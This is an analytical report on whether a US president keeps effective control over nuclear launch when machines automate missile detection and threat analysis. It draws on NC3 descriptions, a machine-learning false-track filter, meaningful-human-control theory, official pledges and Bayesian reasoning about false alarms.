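# Human Control over Nuclear Launch When Detection and Analysis Are Automated

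## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where automation enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, command posts, radio links and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides whether to respond and passes orders to its forces. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but machines do much of the work that precedes any such order. They distinguish the heat of a rocket motor from the background, compute a missile's course and help assemble the information that officers present to the president. "Upstream automation" is the use of machines to detect, track, classify and interpret a possible attack before a launch decision.

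A president could keep every legal power over launch and still depend entirely on the output of automated detection and analysis systems. Whether the president controls the decision or only its last step depends partly on how the steps fit together, how long they take and which ones people still perform.

### From detection to execution

Satellites in the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of missile launches. In *On the Precipice*, a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects SBIRS to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. Ground-based radars then detect the missiles in flight and track them. American practice calls for evidence from both kinds of sensor, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology. However, the United States has retired its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays says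 leaves the country more exposed to missiles approaching from the south.

The sensor data flow to command centres, where signal-processing units search them for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, the system generates an alert when the data cross preset thresholds, then classifies the alert and sends it to centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there compare the alert with other sources before escalating it.

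Officials take a warning further through a series of scripted conference calls over secure lines. In the early calls, they assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and coordinate the response. These calls connect the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces.

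The president can take part from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from an airborne command post. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communication equipment. Planners prepare most of its strike options in advance, though Strategic Command can also tailor options to a crisis as it unfolds. To order a strike, the president selects an option and proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit".

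The Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command then put the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several channels at once. One channel is very-low-frequency radio from aircraft with long trailing antennas, which submarines can receive without surfacing. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to carry out the order. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that only an authenticated command can open. Land-based missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled after launch.

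### The time budget

Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes. For missiles from submarines, for regional missiles and for hypersonic weapons he gives "only minutes". If the president wants to launch before the warheads land, the whole sequence has to fit inside that interval, so the president's own share is a remainder. Write *W* for the warning time, *A* for the time that passes before the president's briefing begins and *E* for the time the forces need to receive, check and execute an order. The president then has

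*W* − *A* − *E*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* and *E* are five minutes each. A 30-minute warning then leaves the president 20 minutes, a 15-minute warning leaves five, and a submarine-launched missile that arrives ten minutes after detection leaves none. The remaining time also has to cover the briefing, any talk with advisers and the choice among options, so the president has even less time to ask whether the warning is true.

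This deadline matters only if a president follows a policy of launch under attack, which here means launching after warning of an incoming strike but before its warheads destroy the forces to be used. (Usage varies. Hays calls a launch on confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning" and reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.) A president could instead wait out the entire first strike and retaliate later, relying on submarines at sea, the most survivable part of the arsenal. According to Hays, American plans contain elements of all these approaches, and the government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would follow. The problem of checking a machine's warning is therefore most severe for a president who intends to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, and much less severe for one prepared to wait.

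### Four functions that machines can take over

Engineers who study automation have a standard way of dividing a task like this one into four functions, described in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Information acquisition is sensing and registering data. Information analysis is drawing inferences from the data, including predictions. Decision selection is choosing among alternatives, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper is intended to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and it warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

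The American launch sequence fits the scheme fairly well:

| Function | Step in the sequence | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Satellites detect a launch; radars track it | Sense, process signals, form tracks | Operate the satellites and radars |
| Information analysis | Assessment of the tracks; alert; threat conferences | Combine sensor feeds, characterise the threat, raise alerts | Interpret the data, compare sources, judge the threat |
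| Decision selection | Briefing and choice of an option | Present options and their likely consequences | The president chooses |
| Action implementation | Authentication, transmission, launch | Compose and carry the message | Verify the order and launch |

This report considers systems that heavily automate acquisition and analysis but leave selection and implementation to people. In practice, software can also assist with those last two stages. Saltini and colleagues list command-centre software that rapidly presents leaders with options and their consequences, and other software that composes an authenticated order once a human has decided. The software that presents options has a larger effect because it can influence which courses of action a hurried president considers at all, while the message software only speeds up carrying out a decision already made.

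Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators actually behave in complex systems. Although this casts doubt on using the models for prediction, the four functions remain useful for stating which task a machine performs. Experiments are needed to determine how the machine affects the person working with it.

### Automation in service

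Missile warning has relied on computers from the beginning. Hays's history of the American system starts with SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed in the same decade, used automatic signal processing to find possible missiles among cluttered radar returns, which was too difficult for unaided operators. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were automatically recognising the infrared signatures of missile plumes. For decades, no one has personally inspected the raw evidence of an attack, so human inspection is a poor baseline for judging newer systems.

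The systems in use today are semi-automated. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes early-warning technology, such as the upgraded early-warning radars, that detects and tracks possible launches while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. Further along the chain, according to Saltini and colleagues, algorithms in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combine the raw feeds and characterise potential threats, and separate software tracks the readiness of American nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units. Because much of the network is secret, Saltini and her co-authors worked from open sources and inferred some of the connections. Their list is good evidence of the kinds of task that machines perform, but weaker evidence of how any one program works.

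The most recent large change is to the ground software that processes data from the infrared satellites. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado accepted a new version for operational use, as part of a programme called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, said the software was faster, more accurate, better protected against cyberattack and more automated in its work with the sensors, but did not mention machine learning in its announcement. SciTec (2025), the contractor that sells the software, claimed "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing made the system far more sensitive, able to detect stealthier threats sooner and follow them for longer. The evidence that the software uses machine learning throughout is therefore the contractor's own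 statement.

### The false-track filter

John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that sensors produce more false tracks as they become more sensitive. A false track is a series of detections that looks like a missile but comes from something else. Northrop was then developing a program to deal with false tracks, called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning.

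The Space Force wanted the filter because false alarms far outnumber real missile events. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the service's Space Systems Command, reported that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month. The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones as the data arrive. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real events.

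An 80 percent cut would still leave roughly 1,300 false tracks a month, or about 240 for each real one. The filter's perfect record on real events is harder to interpret because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study. If the sample had the same mix as everyday traffic, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones, and a filter that kept all 83 could still discard up to about 3.5 percent of real tracks in the long run (at the 95 percent confidence level). A sample with more real launches would support a stronger claim, but no sample could include a nuclear missile attack, since none has taken place. Northrop planned to add new weapons to the training scenarios as foreign militaries introduced them, so it is unclear how the filter would treat a weapon that had not yet been added.

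Accounts of the program also differ on whether operators see the tracks that the software doubts. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators", and quoted the official behind the project, Anita McCorvey, as wanting operators to have nothing left to do except make the final decision. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software marks a track as doubtful but still shows it to an operator, who decides. This lets the operator recognize a real missile that the software has doubted. If the software instead removes tracks before anyone sees them, the operator's final decision covers only the tracks that remain. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*, a research project on infrared satellite data, aims to give analysts more information by combining a false-data filter with a tool for comparing a new track with historical ones.

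It is unclear what became of Northrop's filter. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by the end of March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that it would enter use at the SBIRS ground stations that year. There appears to have been no announcement that it did. Late in 2026, Agahi still described it as software that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that could help operators "if successful". It may be in use, it may have been added to the FORGE software under another name, or the Space Force may have dropped it.

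### Plans and stated intentions

In September 2026 Military Times reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The unit said existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep their models of the threat current.

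The requirements allow no more than five seconds between the arrival of data and the display of results, and the unit would prefer two. Alerts must carry confidence scores and support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". An analyst in the loop has to act before the process continues, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in. An automated workflow requires neither human action nor supervision. The unit also wants direct machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command-and-control processes.

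The Military Times report describes a project for missile defence, where operators must decide quickly which incoming objects to target with scarce interceptors. It does not connect the project with nuclear command, but the same kind of product could serve missile warning. The five-second latency limit is about half a percent of a 15-minute warning, so the computation would take almost none of the president's time. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could even give the president more time, because clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more people. But nobody can review video, radar returns and intelligence reports in five seconds. An operator would first see a finished judgment with a score attached, and inspecting the evidence afterwards would use up some of the remaining minutes.

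In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised to keep a human in the loop. Saltini and colleagues note that his annual posture statement was the command's first to include a section on AI and NC3, and that he considered AI central to modernising the NC3 network. He described AI as a way to process data, share information with allies and support decisions.

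Observers disagree about how much has changed since. Saltini and her co-authors thought it highly likely in 2025 that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated. Part of their evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but testing models on research problems, or for the nuclear risks they might pose, is quite different from installing them in a warning centre. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The later assessments seem more accurate for the newest kinds of AI. They are compatible with the warning system containing a great deal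 of older automation and, if SciTec's description is accurate, machine learning in the satellite software.

The Defense Department classifies the directives under which it certifies NC3 systems, so the public cannot learn what error rate a machine-learning component would have to meet, or whether any has met it. New satellites are also straining certification. The SBIRS satellites passed a rigorous process meant to ensure that they introduce no ambiguity or error into the chain of command. The military is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites, some of which may contribute to nuclear warning without having passed that process, and Hays considers it an open question how much weight their data should carry.

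### Russia and China

Far less is public about the other large nuclear powers. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's network as a vast Cold War system, like the American one, that links hundreds of sites on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler network and little old hardware to work around, so it can introduce modern technology faster. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. None of this establishes how much detection and analysis Russia or China has automated, what their operators see on their screens, or how much time their leaders would have to question a warning.

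## Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the legally recognised power to select a launch option and order its execution. In the United States, only the president has it. Effective control is the power to make the outcome follow one's own judgment, even when the information supplied is wrong. Suppose a president who wants to retaliate only against a real attack orders a launch because of a false alarm. If the codes work and the crews obey, the president has exercised formal authority but lacked effective control, because the order caused a launch the president wanted to avoid.

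Effective control comes in degrees, since a leader might catch some false warnings and miss others. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats scientists' control over what they come to know through machine learning as a continuum, and the same view fits a president who relies on a warning system.

### Influence and responsibility

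A president can influence the response to a warning without controlling it. A president who receives a false warning can choose a smaller strike or use two of the remaining minutes to ask questions. Either choice changes what happens, but it gives the president control only if it makes a launch less likely when the warning is false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that a person can be present and able to alter some parts of a process without being able to influence the parts that matter most morally. They borrow an extreme example from Horowitz and Scharre, of a person whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on.

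Responsibility is also different from control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, separates three senses of responsibility. A person is accountable if blame or punishment would be appropriate, and answerable if they can be expected to explain the decision. An act is attributable to a person if it reflects their values and identity. A president who launched on a false warning would certainly be answerable, because nobody else could have given the order. Whether the president also deserved blame would depend on what they knew and could have done. Being answerable for a launch is therefore poor evidence of having controlled it.

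People can also be responsible for something they no longer control. The standard example is a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely by the time of the crash but had chosen to drink. Similarly, a president could deserve blame for approving a launch policy that left no time to question a warning, even if the president had little control when the warning came.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 helped make it a common demand. Many governments and scholars adopted the principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. Simply placing an operator somewhere in the chain did not seem enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives the usual reasons: the operator may know only what the system provides, may have very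 little time, and may be swayed by how the system presents information.

To make the idea more exact, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. They use "system" to mean the people and procedures as well as the machine.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The phrase "respond to" gets its precise meaning from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be the proposition that an attack is under way, and let *M* be the whole process that produces a warning. *M* tracks *P* if

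- were *P* false, *M* would not report *P*; and
- were *P* true, *M* would report *P*.

Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error on the pictures it was given. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A missile classifier trained mainly on test launches at known sites could have the same fault, recognising the site instead of the missile.

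The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so the system is not under meaningful human control.

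Neither condition requires the person to be the president. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a system to count as controlled when it tracks the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers but not those of its operator. A warning system could therefore meet their standard because its engineers were careful and a general was well informed, even if the president understood nothing about it and could not have recognised a false alarm. That might be a good arrangement, but it would not give the president effective control.

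*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) proposes a standard closer to the president's situation, extending meaningful human control to systems that only advise. Human decision-makers must be able to assess whether the machine's perceptual inferences are true, form well-informed judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. This is meant to let them act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the system would not correct itself. If time pressure or overload prevents this, the paper calls the arrangement a "procedural façade of control", even if a human approves every action.

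### A test for the leader's control

A person has effective control over a launch, rather than just the power to order it, if they would have decided otherwise had the warning been false.

The test of what the human adds is whether they would still order a launch if there were no attack but the same alert appeared with the same confidence score. Asking only what would have happened without an attack does not isolate the human's contribution, because a reliable machine would have raised no alert and no one would have ordered a launch. The order would depend on the facts only because the machine's alert did, and a person who obeyed every alert mechanically would do equally well by that measure.

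A leader who rejects every warning will reject all the false ones, so the test must also measure how often the leader rejects true ones. Let *r*<sub>F</sub>, the leader's catch rate, be the probability that the leader rejects a false warning, and let *r*<sub>T</sub> be the probability that the leader rejects a true one. If both are 30 percent, the leader is cautious but cannot tell true warnings from false ones. If *r*<sub>F</sub> is 90 percent and *r*<sub>T</sub> is 10 percent, the leader's decision depends largely on whether an attack is happening.

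The test is meant for leaders who are willing to launch on warning. A leader who has firmly decided to wait for detonations keeps control in a different way, because that decision determines the outcome whatever the warning system reports. Missed attacks also raise a different problem, because a leader who receives no alert has nothing to reject. The first explosions will reveal the error, though with terrible loss of life, and submarines at sea can still retaliate. A false alarm cannot be corrected in any comparable way once the land-based missiles have launched.

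The test gives different answers for three leaders.

The first leader sees only a warning light. If it came on by mistake, they would see the same thing as in a real attack and give the same order, so they have almost no effective control despite having complete formal authority. They might refuse to launch if relations with the supposed attacker were calm and an attack made no sense. This would give some protection against false alarms, but it would also lead them to disregard a true warning of a surprise attack.

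The second leader sees the light and can also question a radar crew. If something other than a missile had set off an infrared satellite, the crew would find nothing on its radar and tell the leader, who could then decide differently. This works only if any real missiles would be within the radar's view, the crew answers before the deadline, and the leader is willing to believe the crew over the alert. The crew must also be looking at its own radar returns. If its screen displayed a conclusion that software had already drawn from the satellite data, its answer would give the leader no new information.

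The third leader decided long ago to launch if satellites and radars both reported a large attack. Both now report one, the reports are true, and the leader follows the doctrine and orders a launch. The outcome is what the leader wanted, but this does not show that the leader controlled it on the day, because the leader would have given the same order if both reports had been false. The leader did control the choice of doctrine, which was made in calm conditions with time to consider the risk of error. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would have kept many false alarms from leading to a launch.

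*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by how close they are to an action. The intention to brake now, for example, is a "proximal" reason for braking. A launch doctrine expresses more distant reasons, such as the wish to retaliate against a large attack, and a launch can fit those reasons even if no one judges at the time that the warning is true. The leader is still answerable for choosing such a rule, just as someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is answerable for deciding that way. A leader who inherited the doctrine and never examined it had even less control.

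### The argument in four premises

The claim that automation moves control away from the leader can now be set out in full.

1. **Dependence.** The leader's belief that an attack is under way rests on upstream outputs.
2. **Acceptance.** People given a wrong output usually accept it.
3. **No check.** The time available does not allow independent verification.
4. **Transfer.** Whoever fixes what the system reports thereby settles the decision.

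Dependence, Acceptance and No check support the weak conclusion that the leader keeps formal authority but loses effective control. With Transfer added, they support the strong conclusion that the people who design the system gain the control the leader has lost.

Dependence is hard to deny, since no president can personally see a missile rise from the other side of the world. But it proves little without both Acceptance and No check. A leader with no time to verify an alert could still reject it as implausible, so No check is not sufficient without Acceptance. Acceptance is not sufficient by itself either, because people who at first accepted a wrong alert might then have an hour in which contrary evidence forced them to change their minds.

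Reasonable people can accept a wrong output from a machine that is nearly always right, because following it is the best policy available. This is justified reliance. It differs from automation bias, the psychologists' term for giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. A leader who practises justified reliance will still launch on the rare false alarm. The premise is about how often people reject wrong outputs, whatever their reasons.

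Much therefore depends on the word "usually". If leaders rejected four false warnings in ten while acting on nearly all true ones, they would have kept a fair amount of control by the standards of most jobs, but in nuclear war, acting on the other six false warnings would be appalling. How far the weak conclusion holds depends on the catch rate, the share of false warnings that leaders reject, so experiments that measure this rate are directly relevant to it.

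In support of No check, Amoroso and colleagues argue that the minutes a fast system saves may be spent checking its results. High accuracy in tests indicates how often a system errs, but not whether it is erring now. They also discuss press reports from Gaza in which a person who reviewed targets proposed by an AI system described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Reviewers had the power to reject any name on the list, so the case illustrates how people can hold formal authority while checking very little. It is weak evidence about what a president would do, because the reports rest on unnamed sources and the hurry came from commanders' demands for more targets, whereas a president's deadline would come from a missile's flight time.

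Transfer is a different kind of claim, because control that one person loses need not pass to anybody else. Suppose an engineer sets a system's decision threshold, the strength of evidence at which it reports an event as an attack, and years later the threshold lets a false alarm through. The engineer helped to cause what followed, but knows nothing about this alarm and can do nothing about it. The test question therefore has the same answer for the engineer as for the leader with one light: the engineer does the same thing whether or not the alarm is false. Defenders of Transfer would have to show that fixing a general rule in advance is itself a form of control over the decisions that follow. If they cannot, the weak conclusion could still be true, and nobody would be in control in a false alarm.

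### Dependence on human staff

An obvious objection is that leaders have always relied on other people's reports. Presidents in 1960 did not operate the radars themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly observe that airline pilots have to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work they cannot repeat. If relying on others destroyed control, no pilot or president would ever have had any.

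The usual reply is that people can be questioned and can dissent. A president can ask an officer what the crew saw, whether the radar has had problems this week, and whether anyone in the room disagrees. The officer can also raise a doubt the president hadn't thought to ask about, or refuse to endorse the report. These exchanges are likely to go differently when the warning is false, as the counterfactual test requires.

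Questioning officers about an automated warning helps when someone in the chain of command has evidence separate from the machine's output, or knows how the machine tends to fail. An officer whose only evidence is that output can add little to it, and when asked "are you sure?" will repeat the machine's confidence score.

People also dissent less readily than the reply assumes. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that subordinates may copy their superiors' lenient attitude towards the machine. They add that an operator who wrongly overrides a system is personally blamed, while one who goes along with it can blame the system. An officer who dismissed a real nuclear attack as a false alarm would have reason to fear much worse than blame.

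Designers can let users question a machine's classification by showing them the raw track behind it or letting them compare it with a second sensor's data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty not to make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

The objection succeeds against any version of the argument that treats dependence on machines as a loss of control in itself. A leader needs a source, whether a person or an instrument, that would probably give a different report if the alarm were false. If automation replaces several crews, each with its own evidence, with one combined picture that everyone reads, the leader loses the separate evidence that staff used to provide. But the leader may lose nothing if the crews keep their own sensors and feel free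 to object. The argument therefore has to rest on Acceptance and No check.

### What the official pledges protect

The most broadly worded official pledge is in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. In a passage quoted in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about beginning or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "executing" protects formal authority, while "informing" extends the promise to the earlier work of detection and analysis, and so bears on effective control.

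However, the promise at each stage is only that a human will be in the loop, and an operator with five seconds to confirm a classification would satisfy it. SIPRI also notes that governments have yet to spell out fully which actions count as critical. Another passage of the review, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review*, comes closer to describing effective control. The administration claimed there that American sensors would allow "a deliberative process" with enough time for the president to gather information, and that American forces could withstand an initial attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the second claim because it means the president could wait, but objected that the forces are still arranged so that a president might have to decide in ten minutes.

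In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use (quoted in Saltini, 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*).

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision itself and does not mention informing it. The wording clearly protects only formal authority, since a leader who launches because of a false alarm has still made the decision. A generous reader could take "control" to include the ability to judge whether a warning is true. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and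 AI* that the statement was much simpler and less expansive than the American pledge. He would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

According to the summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, affect how the weapons function or alter how commands are validated. Decisions by the president to use nuclear weapons must continue to require "positive human actions". These safeguards ensure that an order is genuine and that a human gives it, but they would not stop a president from giving a genuine order because of a false alarm.

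Two advocacy groups describe the section differently. Encode, which says it helped develop the provision, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section permits AI in early warning and keeps the final authorisation human. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* presents the section as a statement that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. Encode's description fits the listed safeguards better, because they do not require anyone to be able to assess a warning, as Amoroso and his co-authors would, or to understand the system, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would.

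Other governments have said less or been less precise. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI that calls for "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. Similar language was dropped from an American-led declaration of 2023 because, SIPRI reports, officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that it might make a human decision to use them seem legitimate. Russia has taken no clear official position. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces has called replacing humans in the decision "currently impractical", saying the technology is not yet fully studied, which leaves open what Russia might do once it is. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the November 2026 issue of Arms Control Today, still called for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational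 safeguards.

The best defence of the pledges starts from their drafters' aim, which was to prevent a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. Chris McGuire, a former official who says he suggested such a pledge at the White House in 2021, recalled in ChinaTalk that Defense Department staff wondered why anyone would do such a thing. He considers it "profoundly wrong" to read the pledge as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, because AI could greatly improve warning and detection. In his view, the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president.

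Critics of "human in the loop" language sometimes underestimate this position. Formal authority is necessary for effective control because a leader without the power to refuse could not stop a mistaken launch even with perfect information. It also preserves a point at which doubt from any source, such as a telephone call or a sceptical officer, can still prevent a launch. Narrow wording is also practical because China and the United States could both accept it, whereas a promise to keep machines out of the analysis of warnings would have condemned systems that both sides of the Cold War relied on for decades.

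The defence shows that the pledges are worth having. Some experts whom SIPRI cites go too far in saying that, without benchmarks and further rules, the pledges are "little more than an illusion of safety". But the defence does not answer the four-premise argument, which already assumes that a human makes the final decision. Saltini notes that even a promise to give humans the final say has no simple means of verification, and it would be harder still to verify that a leader could recognise a false warning. A government could still promise some of the conditions for recognising one, such as having an officer with evidence from a separate sensor review every warning and letting that officer report doubts directly to the president. Such a promise would fit most naturally under the word "informing" in the 2022 review.

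## How much a human adds when the machine is usually right

A leader's belief that an attack is under way depends on the warning system's output and on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how the two combine. It also shows that even a perfectly rational leader, free of automation bias, may add little to a good detector.

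### What an alarm proves

Let *p* be the prior probability, the chance that an attack is under way before anyone consults the detector. Let *h* be the hit rate, the probability of an alarm during a real attack, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when there is no attack. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that in calm times the probability of an attack, before officers consult the detector, is 1 in 100,000. In a million consultations, there would be ten attacks, of which the detector would catch 9.9 on average, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 9 percent chance of attack. In a grave crisis, if the probability before consulting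 the detector were 1 in 100, the same alarm would mean about a 99 percent chance.

Someone who ignored the prior might mistake the detector's 99 percent hit rate for a 99 percent chance of attack, even in calm times. This error is called base-rate bias. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial signals, warns astronomers against it using the same prior, ten artificial signals in a million.

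In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *h*/*f*, or 9,900, so the difference between 9 and 99 percent comes entirely from the prior. A leader's knowledge of the world matters because it can inform that prior. The leader may know how tense relations are with the supposed attacker, or may doubt that anyone would attack in the way the sensors indicate, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did during a satellite alarm in 1983.

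The leader also decides how sure to be before launching. A leader who considers a mistaken launch 1,000 times worse than failing to launch during a real attack should launch only if the odds of an attack are better than 1,000 to 1. The crisis alarm gives odds of about 100 to 1, so this leader should refuse. The premise of Dependence is therefore true of the sensor evidence, but a leader can still contribute a prior and a judgment of the stakes.

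A leader's prior belief can also be wrong, and an enemy can exploit it. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an attacker might convince American watch officers that a large nuclear explosion at high altitude was a meteorite. Officers already tend to look for harmless explanations when they think a surprise attack is very unlikely. False alarms secretly arranged by the enemy would make them even more reluctant to declare an emergency.

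### When software supplies the prior

Intelligence analysts help form a leader's prior. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an analyst who revises the probability of an attack as signals arrive and must decide whether to alert a superior or wait for more information. Software could do part of this work. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned synthesis engine, for example, would use intelligence reports as well as sensor data. If the leader took the prior from such a tool, both parts of the Bayesian calculation would come from automation.

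This might still be an improvement if the tool identified crises accurately and used evidence separate from the detector's. Suppose the tool gives a warning in every real attack and on 1 in 1,000 other occasions. Its warning then raises the probability of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, the crisis prior used above. An alarm from the detector should then raise it to 99 percent, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. If the tool uses signals from the detector's satellites as evidence of a crisis, one fault can cause both warnings. The table shows the effect of changing how often the false warnings coincide while the error rates stay the same.

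| Share of the detector's false alarms that also set off the tool | False double warnings per million occasions | Chance of attack after a double warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (pure chance) | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Half | 50 | 17% |
| All | 100 | 9% |

In the last row, the tool adds no information beyond the detector's, but the leader still sees two warnings that agree. The screen would look the same as in the first row. An officer who knew that the tool used the satellite feed could advise the leader to treat the two warnings as one. The leader could also keep a prior that does not depend on the warning network, based perhaps on a recent conversation with the other country's leader.

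### Two detectors watching one event

Human officers can also examine the sensor data themselves. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes any detector, human or machine, by its decision threshold and its sensitivity. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the number of standard deviations between the detector's average reading when a signal is present and its average when there is only noise. A detector with a *d′* of zero can only guess. If signals and noise are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, a *d′* of 1 gives 69 percent correct answers and a *d′* of 2 gives 84 percent.

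Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to factories, flight decks and control rooms where an automated monitor raises an alarm and a human confirms or rejects it. They treated the human and the monitor as two noisy detectors affected by some of the same random disturbances. Engineers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best results for the pair, because those also depend on how the human monitors the system and what other work the human has to do.

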